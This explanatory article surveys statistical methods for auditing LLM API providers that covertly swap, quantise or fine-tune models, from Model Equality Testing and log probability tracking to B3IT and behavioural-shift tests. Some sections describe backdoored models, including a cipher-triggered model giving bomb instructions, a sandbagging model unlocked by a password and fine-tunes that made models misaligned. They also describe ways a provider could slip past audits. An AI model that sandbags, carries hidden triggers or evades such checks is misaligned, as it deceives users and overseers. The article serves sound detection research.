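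Complete swaps were much easier to detect. Gao and colleagues compared five open-weight models with each other and with eight more, including five from OpenAI. Tokenizers differ in how they split text, so the researchers compared characters instead of tokens, which makes the test weaker. The test still detected every swap 100% of the time, except swaps between Llama models.

One exception is the swap that a dishonest provider might find most tempting, in which Llama 3.1 8B answers in place of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The power was 53% for this swap and 75% when the two models were reversed. A larger sample would probably increase the power. When Gao and colleagues went from 10 to 50 samples per prompt, power rose from 38% to 100% against a 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B and from 30% to 96% against an 8-bit version.

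In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers serving four Llama models. They counted an endpoint as deviating only if its outputs differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and half precision. Eleven endpoints did: all four at Amazon, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Even on the most expensive endpoint, a round of testing cost less than a dollar.

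Some of the deviations were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's continuations of the same prompt resembled each other more than the genuine model's did. A lower temperature would have the same effect, so the deviation doesn't mean Perplexity was serving another company's model. Gao and colleagues had asked for a temperature of 1 but couldn't check whether providers used it.

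### Sending each prompt only once

Model Equality Testing needs several answers to the same prompt, which costs money and may look suspicious to the provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. To compensate, the auditor uses the genuine model to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

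In the coin example, the auditor needed 93 answers from each side because both rates were uncertain. If the auditor can run the genuine model enough times to establish that it says "heads" exactly 70% of the time, about 44 answers from the endpoint are enough.

The test reduces each answer to a single number, its log-rank. At each position in the answer, the genuine model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor records the rank of the token that actually appears. The log-rank is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. It is zero if every token was the one the model ranked first, and it rises as the tokens fall lower in the model's rankings. Zhu and colleagues tried five ways of scoring answers and found that this one separated models best.

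For each prompt, the auditor then calculates where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 genuine ones:

r = (number of genuine answers with a lower score + U × number with the same score) / 100

Here U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the endpoint's answer scores higher than 63 of the genuine answers and ties with none, r is 0.63. When the endpoint serves the genuine model, its answer is another draw from the same source and is equally likely to have any rank among the genuine answers. Over 100 prompts, the values of r should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a different model is answering, its text will often be improbable under the genuine model, and more values than expected will be close to 1.

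To check for evenness, the auditor sorts the n values from smallest to largest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎)²

where r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Each term compares a value with where it would be if the spread were perfectly even. A large total leads to an alarm.

One request per prompt is enough here because r is an answer's position among the genuine model's answers, which can be compared even between prompts as different as a maths question and a request for a poem. The test only works if the auditor has the weights and knows the temperature and other settings, so it can't be used to check a reseller of GPT or Claude, whose weights are secret. It would also miss a substitute that wrote different things but whose answers had the same range of log-ranks.

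Zhu and colleagues compared their rank-based test with Model Equality Testing, using 100 requests for each test. They varied the share of requests that a substitute model answered from none to all and averaged the power over that range, so even a very good test scores below 100%. When the substitute was a 4-bit version of the original model, the rank-based test averaged 39% for Gemma 2 9B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 64% for Llama 3.2 3B, while Model Equality Testing averaged 21%, 50% and 63%. Neither test scored above 16% for any 8-bit version.

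Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on four live endpoints. On two endpoints serving Llama 3.2 3B, each test detected a difference in at least 94% of trials. On Hugging Face's Mistral 7B endpoint, Model Equality Testing detected a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in 19%. The endpoint was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored it, Model Equality Testing detected a difference in 21% of trials.

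That false alarm had a simple cause, but honest providers differ in many less obvious ways. To tolerate normal differences in settings, an auditor has to set a higher threshold. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, both tests then lose all their power against a provider that uses a different model for 10% of 200 requests.

### An audit of resold models

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published audit of resellers. It covers "shadow APIs", the paper's term for services that sell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers searched the code accompanying papers from two major 2024 conferences for the addresses of such services, then looked for other projects that used the same addresses. They found 17 services, which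 187 research papers had relied on. Fifteen of the services had individual operators with no transparent identity.

Between September and December 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in depth. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for a total of 24 endpoints. The developers' own APIs provided the reference samples. The two main methods for checking identity were Model Equality Testing and LLMmap, an existing fingerprinting tool that sends prompts designed to bring out differences between models and finds the closest match in a database.

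LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version. One service's GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Two services appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model.

Model Equality Testing compared answers to four sets of questions and found significant differences in 40 of 66 comparisons. If all the endpoints were faithful, chance alone would produce about three. Results varied greatly between services, with significant differences in 19 of 22 comparisons at one and 7 of 22 at another.

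To check how reliable these results were, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three serving the claimed model and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap had a false positive rate of 3% and a power of 95%, while Model Equality Testing had a false positive rate of about 5% and a power of about 81%. These false positive rates are far too low to explain the number of mismatches. But LLMmap's database contained all three substitutes, and the real services may have been running models that it did not contain.

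On two services, the endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, which has only nine billion parameters. Yet their accuracy on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than the official GPT-5's, and a model that small could hardly come so close. By LLMmap's measure, both endpoints were also much further from the official GPT-5 than repeated runs of the official model were from each other. There is therefore good evidence that the endpoints weren't behaving like GPT-5, but only weak evidence that GLM-4-9B was answering. A model missing from the database seems at least as likely.

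LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but the resold versions answered only about 37% of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have been running the real model with reduced reasoning to save money. If they are right, a customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

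The audit gives researchers good reason not to report results from such services under the name of the official model. Zhang and colleagues chose the three services partly for their popularity and range of models, so the 46% isn't an estimate for the whole market. They point out that a fingerprint match can't prove which model was running or that the operator meant to deceive anyone. A reseller may itself have bought access from someone who swapped the model.

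### What a cooperating provider can prove

An outside auditor has to rely on statistics because a genuine model can give many different answers to the same prompt. A provider can remove most of this variation by revealing the random numbers it used to sample the answers.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, make use of the fact that computers generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers. Many systems choose each token by adding random noise to the logits and taking the token with the highest total:

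token = the i that maximises zᵢ + T × gᵢ

where zᵢ is the logit of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise of a particular kind (Gumbel noise), which makes the choices follow the softmax probabilities. Anyone with the weights, the settings and the seed can repeat the calculation and see which token should have come out.

For example, three tokens might have logits of 2, 1 and 0 at a temperature of 1. If the seed gives noise of 0.3, 1.6 and −0.2, the totals are 2.3, 2.6 and −0.2, so the second token is chosen because its total is highest. If a quantised model has logits of 2.2, 0.8 and 0 instead, its totals with the same noise are 2.5, 2.4 and −0.2, so it produces the first token. The verifier records how far the first token fell short of the second in its own calculation, which is 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3. The test score is the average of this shortfall over many tokens.

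In the coin example, a shared seed greatly reduces the number of answers needed. The genuine model and the substitute would give different answers on 20% of seeds. If the calculation were perfectly repeatable, a single mismatch would reveal the substitute, and eight answers would give an 83% chance of catching it. Without the shared seed, the test would need 93 answers per side for 80% power.

Repeating a calculation doesn't always give identical results, but Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier measures how many mismatches to expect from machines running the model as claimed, then checks for more than that. The method could tell 4-bit versions from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. Storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8-bit precision is a subtler change, and detecting it typically took between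 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

A good score is strong evidence that the declared weights and settings produced the text the verifier checked. The provider doesn't have to do any extra computation, but it has to reveal how it picks tokens and let customers set the seed. The verifier has to run the model over the finished text, which is several times faster than generating it. The biggest limitation is that the verifier needs the weights, so a developer can use the method to check its own servers, and customers can use it on open-weight models but not closed ones.

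Auditors can already run a limited version of the test without help by setting the temperature to zero. The model then always picks the most likely token, so the seed doesn't matter. However, a provider could serve the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

Karvonen and colleagues also describe a variant in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activity along with the text. This detects 4-bit quantisation from two tokens and doesn't need a shared seed. The record shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, since a provider could run the genuine model over text from another source. A provider that did this would lose most of the savings from using a cheaper model. The provider has to modify its software to produce the records, and sending them takes between under half a byte and about 30 bytes per token, depending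 on the hardware and the certainty required.

With trusted hardware, customers don't need to compare outputs. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could run a model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. At startup, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads, which is a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip signs a report containing this hash, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's. The program inside the environment then checks the hash of the model's weights. It also holds its own encryption key, so customers can tell they are connected to the sealed program, and the provider can't interfere with the traffic.

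In a test with Llama 3 8B on a single Nvidia H100 chip, this protection reduced the number of tokens per second by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64. The wait for the first token grew by 9% and 16% respectively. These slowdowns are modest for a busy provider. Adoption is the greater obstacle, because the provider needs recent chips and must publish its inference program so that others can check what the hash stands for.

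For an open-weight model, anyone can compute the hash of the published weights and confirm that the endpoint is using them. For a closed model, the hash can only show that the same name always refers to the same weights. That would rule out a silent swap or covert fine-tuning after the first check, but not before it. In both cases, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of trusting the provider to be honest about the model.

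## Testing for covert fine-tuning

Without trusted hardware, an auditor who suspects covert fine-tuning has to look for its effects in the model's outputs. The auditor rarely knows the subject of the fine-tuning, so the test prompts will probably be unrelated to it. The auditor may still detect it, because training a model on one subject usually shifts its outputs on others.

This happens because a language model doesn't keep a separate set of weights for each subject. Most weights affect the logits for every prompt. If training moves each weight θⱼ by a small amount δⱼ, the logit of token i changes by roughly

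Δzᵢ ≈ Σⱼ (∂zᵢ/∂θⱼ) δⱼ

where each derivative measures how strongly one weight affects that logit for the prompt in question. The training examples determine the changes δⱼ. On an unrelated prompt, the logits would stay the same only if billions of small effects happened to cancel out.

Gao and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a model on one kind of text changes its output on another. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples at a low learning rate, then prompted it and the original with the same kind of Wikipedia fragments as before. They compared the outputs using Model Equality Testing, their test based on the maximum mean discrepancy. After one pass through the training data (42 steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. Its power increased faster when they trained on Wikipedia text instead. They conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard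 to confine to one kind of text.

### Tracking log probabilities

Model Equality Testing uses only text, and detecting a small change in probability from text takes many samples. Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability from 50% to 51%. An auditor who counts tokens would need about 39,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it to have 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. The same change raises the token's log probability by 0.02. If individual readings of the log probability have a standard deviation of 0.02, about 16 readings from before the change and 16 from after it give the same power and false positive rate.

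Chauvin and colleagues built log probability tracking on this advantage. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, of which providers return between 5 and 20. After repeating this several times on two dates, the auditor averages the readings for each token and calculates

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens in the readings, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates. If a token is missing from one reading, the auditor gives it the lowest value in that reading, since its true value can't be higher.

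For example, three tokens might average −0.40, −1.40 and −2.40 in the reference sample and −0.43, −1.34 and −2.40 in the new one. The differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0, so S is 0.03. A permutation test then shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

The prompt "x" works almost as well as a longer prompt, even though it is unrelated to the subject of the fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

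Chauvin and colleagues compared methods using TinyChange, a benchmark they created that produces 58 altered versions of a model, many of them only slightly different from the original. Some versions are fine-tuned, either fully or with LoRA, on 1 to 512 conversations. Others have some of their weights removed or random noise added. The researchers used conversations from real users of GPT-4 because training on such ordinary material should change a chat model only subtly. They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each test used ten answers per prompt from each of the two models being compared.

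| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1 prices. The algebra questions did surprisingly well, given how little total exam scores reveal about quantisation. Unlike a total score, this method compares accuracy question by question, so gains on some questions can't cancel out losses on others. The 95% confidence intervals for the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) and log probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) overlap considerably, so the difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy.

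Log probability tracking had its biggest advantage on small changes. It could reliably detect a single step of full fine-tuning. When Chauvin and colleagues removed weights, Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only after half were gone, while log probability tracking reached it with about one in a thousand gone, the smallest share they tried.

All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In a small Qwen model, one step of full fine-tuning moved the weights about 3,000 times as far as one step of LoRA, and even 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as a single full step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that LoRA can change the weights in only a few directions, so it reproduces only part of the full update. But they used the same learning rate for both, and developers usually choose a much higher one for LoRA. A real LoRA fine-tune on thousands of examples would probably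 be easier to detect than the ones they tested.

Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule than in the benchmark when they monitored 189 endpoints hourly and found the changes at Fireworks and Chutes. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the next 24 and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule would almost certainly have missed a few steps of fine-tuning.

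In a combined 42.8 years of tracking, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked some of the providers about the changes, but xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius wouldn't give details, so it is unclear how many of the changes were fine-tuning. At least one probably wasn't, because the tokens at a Chutes endpoint changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change to the tokenizer.

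### Prompts with two tied answers

Of the 710 endpoints on OpenRouter that answered a test request, only 23% returned log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues later developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which is almost as sensitive but needs only text output. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely first output token.

These prompts are most useful when the temperature is close to zero. Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of one token by 0.01 relative to its only rival. The softmax formula gives that token's probability before and after:

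| Temperature | If the two tokens were tied | If the token was already ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

When two answers to a prompt are tied, the model picks each about half the time. At a temperature of 0.001, a tiny change to the model makes it pick one of them almost every time, so a handful of answers will reveal the change. On a prompt without a tie, the model gives the same answer before and after the change.

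Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Let vᵢ be the rate at which the logit of token i changes as the weights move in a particular direction. Their formula then amounts to

SNR² = Var(v) / T²

where T is the temperature and Var(v) is the variance of vᵢ across tokens, weighted by their probabilities at that temperature. For a small change in the weights, quadrupling SNR² means that the auditor needs only a quarter as many answers.

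If two tokens tie for the highest logit and no others come close, each has a probability of ½, and Var(v) is (v₁ − v₂)²/4. This variance stays the same as the temperature falls, so Var(v)/T² grows without limit unless both logits move at exactly the same rate. If the top token's logit is higher than the next by a gap Δ, the second token's probability is roughly e^(−Δ/T), and the variance shrinks in proportion. The exponential shrinks much faster than T², so the ratio falls to zero.

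Exact ties between logits are common in practice, although in theory they should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to small variations between identical requests. To find prompts that produce ties, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token, which are called border inputs. If two tokens are equally likely, three attempts will produce both of them three-quarters of the time. The auditor then sends five border inputs 50 times each to build the reference sample. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt.

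A change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so the model returns the same token every time. But an unchanged model will also give three identical answers to an evenly tied prompt a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, at least one tie would look broken in 76% of checks. B3IT therefore averages a distance over all five prompts. The distance for each prompt is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token's old and new shares of the answers. For an even tie, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model would reach 0.5 on all five prompts only about once in a thousand checks.

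Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and even smaller changes. B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of full fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

A search of 131 commercial endpoints, using 1,000 prompts on each, found at least one border input on 73% of them. With 2,000 prompts and some extra spending on models that reason before answering, the share rose to 78%. B3IT can't be used on the rest unless a longer search or a higher temperature reveals a border input.

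In a separate trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found a lasting change in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the provider had begun sending requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. The only confirmed detection was therefore a model substitution, which B3IT cannot distinguish from fine-tuning.

### Whether the model has become worse

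Log probability tracking and B3IT are so sensitive that a harmless software upgrade can trigger them. To find out whether a model has become worse, an auditor has to measure behaviour that matters, such as how often the model writes toxic text or complies with dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning can cause this kind of harm by accident. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code began answering unrelated questions with the claim that AI should enslave humanity. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *SafeTune* (2026) notes that researchers have found this in several families of open-weight models, including after LoRA fine-tuning.

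*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for changes in a chosen behaviour. A scoring program rates each reply between 0 and 1, for example on toxicity. The null hypothesis is that the distribution of scores has moved by no more than a tolerance ε. An auditor can set ε to zero to look for any change, or raise it to ignore small ones.

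The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and sends each prompt to both the original model and the current one. A small neural network φ, trained only on the scores from earlier prompts, converts the original model's score b and the current model's score b′ into two numbers. The auditor then multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

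and raises an alarm if it ever reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false positive rate. For a rate of 5%, the alarm threshold is 20.

If the scores have moved by no more than ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is never more than e^ε, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many prompts the auditor sends. The test is therefore "anytime-valid", meaning the auditor can check the result after every prompt and stop at any point without raising the false positive rate above 5%.

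Ordinary tests can't be repeated after every new observation without raising the false alarm rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports that a standard test at the 5% level, repeated this way on data in which nothing had changed, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

Suppose φ gives 0.2 for a harmless reply and −0.2 for a toxic one, and the tolerance is zero. If only the current model's reply is toxic, the wealth rises by 40%. If only the original model's reply is toxic, it falls by 40%. Otherwise it stays the same. If the first case occurs on 10% of prompts and the second on 2%, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 130 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.02, it takes about 870 prompts.

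Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training, and tested ten versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 5%.

The researchers also trained Llama 3 separately on five sets of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its average toxicity rose. One of the five resulting models, whose tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. They set the test's tolerance at 0.0038, which was how far the scores moved when they changed only the sampling settings. At that tolerance the test detected all five models. Detection became less likely as they raised the tolerance towards each model's actual distance from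 the original.

This test also responds to improvements. When Richter and colleagues compared Llama 3 with a much better translation model, the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after only 100 samples. An auditor therefore has to look at the scores to see whether the model has become worse. The test also needs a suitable score, and Richter and colleagues consider it an open problem to design one for behaviours such as sandbagging and deception.

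Measuring several behaviours separately can reveal harmful changes that don't show up in an overall score. Kaplan trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The harmful advice made them more self-interested and more willing to comply with harmful requests, but the change would not have shown up in a single score covering all the questions.

One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour grew steadily worse as the harmful share increased. An auditor should therefore test both settings if the endpoint allows it. Kaplan also mentions an earlier experiment in which a 32-billion-parameter model still gave some harmful answers with reasoning on,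 so reasoning may hide the effect less well in larger models.

### When the auditor has the training data

Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and a customer may use this to remove the safeguards. The company has an advantage over an outside auditor because it holds the training data and both versions of the model.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 on eight harmful fine-tunes and five benign ones, with 20 audits of each. The agent could read the training examples, question the model before and after fine-tuning, write code and run a set of harmful requests. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

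One of the harmful models had learned to answer dangerous questions only when the user wrote in a cipher, so it looked safe on ordinary requests. The agent worked out the cipher from the training examples and used it to ask this model and the original how to make a bomb. The original gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave instructions in the same cipher.

| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected at a 1% false positive rate |
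|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| All the tools, including harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2% |

Only someone with the training data can use all the tools. An outside auditor looking for covert fine-tuning doesn't have that data, and neither of the tools that work without it detected more than a fifth of the harmful models.

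Even the 56.2% detection rate is somewhat unreliable, because only 100 audits were of benign models and a 1% false positive rate therefore means a single false alarm. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, the agent would have detected only 6.2% of the harmful fine-tunes. Some of the benign models were also hard to classify. For example, one that Egler and colleagues had trained on Kashmiri occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its replies weren't very useful.

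### Behaviour that appears only on rare inputs

A backdoor may respond only to a phrase that no auditor would think of trying. If a behaviour appears on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, an audit with 1,000 prompts has less than a 10% chance of triggering it. Even if it did, one odd reply among 1,000 would barely change the distribution of scores. Richter and colleagues therefore say that their test isn't designed for backdoors.

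Log probability tracking or B3IT might still detect the training that added a backdoor, because it would change the weights. But neither method would show what the change did, and both would miss a backdoor that was already in the model when the reference sample was taken.

Harmful training can sometimes be detected in a model's internal activations before it shows in the model's text. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) mixed harmful medical advice into the training data of a model with half a billion parameters. Checking the model's text revealed nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%, but comparing its activations with the original model's revealed a share of 1%. The text check used only 30 prompts, so a larger one might have detected a smaller share.

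Activation-matched fine-tuning also needs the suspect model's weights, but it doesn't need an earlier version for comparison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This model learns how the suspect normally processes text, but not how the suspect responds to a trigger absent from those prompts. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for the topics on which their activations differ most.

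In one test, the suspect had a backdoor that made it quote Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts about Harry Potter that showed no obsession still stood out by six standard deviations. Another suspect, a sandbagging model, did badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contained a password. These questions stood out by more than 12 standard deviations, even without the password.

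The method is much less helpful if the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, which an auditor might not think to do. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

A newer approach is to train the suspect model a little further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a limited number of parameters on a small fixed set of prompts and answers can bring out hidden behaviours even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The evidence so far comes from controlled settings, and it is still unknown how this approach compares with other auditing methods.

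## Allowing for honest variation

A test for substitution or fine-tuning can also flag an honest provider that has only changed a setting. Behavioural biometrics, which identifies people by how they type, walk or move a mouse, has a similar problem because nobody types the same way twice.

### Recognising people by their typing

A keystroke system records when a user presses and releases each key. It uses these times to calculate how long the user holds each key and the length of the gaps between keys. To enrol, the user types enough samples for the system to build a profile. The system then measures how far each new sample is from the profile and rejects the sample if the distance is above a threshold.

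A false rejection turns away the genuine user, and a false acceptance lets in an impostor. For an auditor, the false rejection rate is the false positive rate, and the false acceptance rate is 100% minus the power. Raising the threshold reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. An equal error rate of 10% means a false positive rate of 10% and a power of 90%.

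*Keystroke Dynamics*, by Killourhy and Maxion, describes a benchmark they published in 2009, in which 51 people typed the password ".tie5Roanl" 400 times each, in eight sessions at least a day apart. Each of 14 detection methods built a profile from one person's first 200 attempts, then scored that person's last 200 attempts and five attempts by each of the other 50 people. The researchers repeated this with every person as the genuine user and averaged the equal error rates.

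The best method had an average equal error rate of 9.62%. It divides each difference between the new timings and the person's usual ones by how much that timing normally varies, then adds up the results. Without the division, the error rate was 15.29%. Burrows's Delta scales differences in word rates in much the same way. The impostors' samples were their first five attempts at an unfamiliar password, so an impostor who had practised might have been harder to detect.

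Newer systems do better, even with far more people. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) reports on an open competition using data from over 185,000 people, who typed sentences that varied from one sample to the next. The best equal error rates were 3.33% on desktop keyboards and 3.61% on phones. When thresholds were strict enough to let in only 1% of impostors, even the best systems rejected 12% of genuine samples on desktops and 17% on phones.

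Those figures use one threshold for everybody. *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024), which describes the winning system, reports equal error rates of only 0.77% and 1.03% with a separate threshold for each person. The competition set each personal threshold using the same scores that measure the error, so a working system would probably do worse. But the size of the gap suggests that some people's typing varies more than others'. Models differ in this way too, which is a good reason to calibrate a test separately for each one.

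### When the stored profile ages

The competition data can't show how habits change over time, because each person typed all their samples in one sitting. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (Parkinson, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured this change by having 85 people type 40 passwords, four times each, every week for eight weeks. Across four detection methods, equal error rates were between 14.6% and 27.2% when the profile and the new sample came from the same week, and between 25.5% and 37.1% after seven weeks. The rate rose with each extra week for every method.

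One of the four methods had ranked first in 2009. Its equal error rate started at 21%, more than twice what Killourhy and Maxion had found, and reached 33%. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the passwords, the choice of impostors and the weekly schedule all contributed to the higher starting rate, but they couldn't separate the effects. An error rate measured under one set of conditions doesn't reliably predict the rate under another.

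A system can cope with ageing by asking people to enrol again or by updating the profile as new samples come in. Updating creates a weakness that security researchers call frog-boiling, in which an impostor changes their typing a little at a time and the profile follows. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, propose a safeguard. Their system scores each candidate update as

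F = separation − λ × distance from the anchor

where separation is how much further impostors' samples are from the profile than the genuine user's, on average. The anchor is a fixed reference point, and λ sets how heavily the system penalises moving away from it.

An auditor who replaces the reference sample every week with the latest outputs can be fooled in the same way. A provider could move another 2% of its traffic to a cheaper model each week, and comparing one week with the next would reveal very little. Within a year, the cheaper model would be answering every request. To catch this, the auditor should keep the original reference sample and compare all new outputs with it.

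### What changes an honest model's outputs

Unlike a person's habits, a model's weights don't drift by themselves. But providers make many choices about how to run a model, and often don't document them. The table shows how some of these choices would affect the earlier example, in which three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%.

| Source of variation | How it works | Effect on the example |
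|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Divides every logit by T | At 0.5: 87%, 12%, 2% |
| Truncation | Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens; top-p keeps the fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p | With a top-p of 0.9: 73%, 27%, 0% |
| Presence penalty | Subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of any token already used | With a penalty of 1.5 on the first token: 31%, 51%, 19% |
| Repetition penalty | Scales down the logit of any token already used | With a factor of 1.1 on the first token: 62%, 28%, 10% |
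| System prompt | Puts extra text before the user's message | Can change all three greatly |
| Numerical precision | Rounds the weights | Usually shifts all three slightly |
| Hardware and software | Round intermediate results differently | Usually tiny, but can decide between tied tokens |
| Conversation history | Puts earlier messages before the new one | Can change all three greatly |

A presence penalty of 1.5 is realistic. *API-TAIL* found that Qwen's developer applies about that much on its own endpoint. The paper also cites controlled experiments in which changing only the software that runs a model, and not its weights or sampling settings, altered its outputs.

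### Testing against every legitimate setting

If an honest provider may use any of these settings, the auditor needs a composite null hypothesis, which covers them all. Let C be the set of legitimate configurations. The null hypothesis is that the genuine model produced the outputs while running under some configuration c in C. To reject it, the auditor has to show that no configuration in C plausibly explains the outputs.

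Suppose the genuine model answers "heads" 70% of the time with default settings, and between 60% and 80% with other legitimate settings. An auditor collects 400 answers and tests them against 70% alone, aiming for a 5% false positive rate. An honest provider whose settings give 60% would fail this test about 99% of the time. To keep false positives to 5% for every honest provider, the auditor should raise an alarm only if the share of "heads" is below about 56% or above 83%. This test would still catch a substitute that answers "heads" 50% of the time. A substitute that answers "heads" 65% of the time would go undetected however many answers the auditor collected, because an honest provider could produce the same share.

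*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, reduces this loss of power by separating two kinds of change. A different temperature or a repetition penalty makes a whole batch of answers more or less predictable. A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model leaves most answers unchanged but produces a few that look odd. The test corrects for the overall shift and counts the answers that still stand out.

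The auditor needs the genuine model's weights. For each returned answer, the auditor runs the model over the text and calculates

z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Here sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives that token at temperature T. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal at that position when the model generates the token itself. The result is how many standard deviations the answer's surprisal is above the average for the model's own text.

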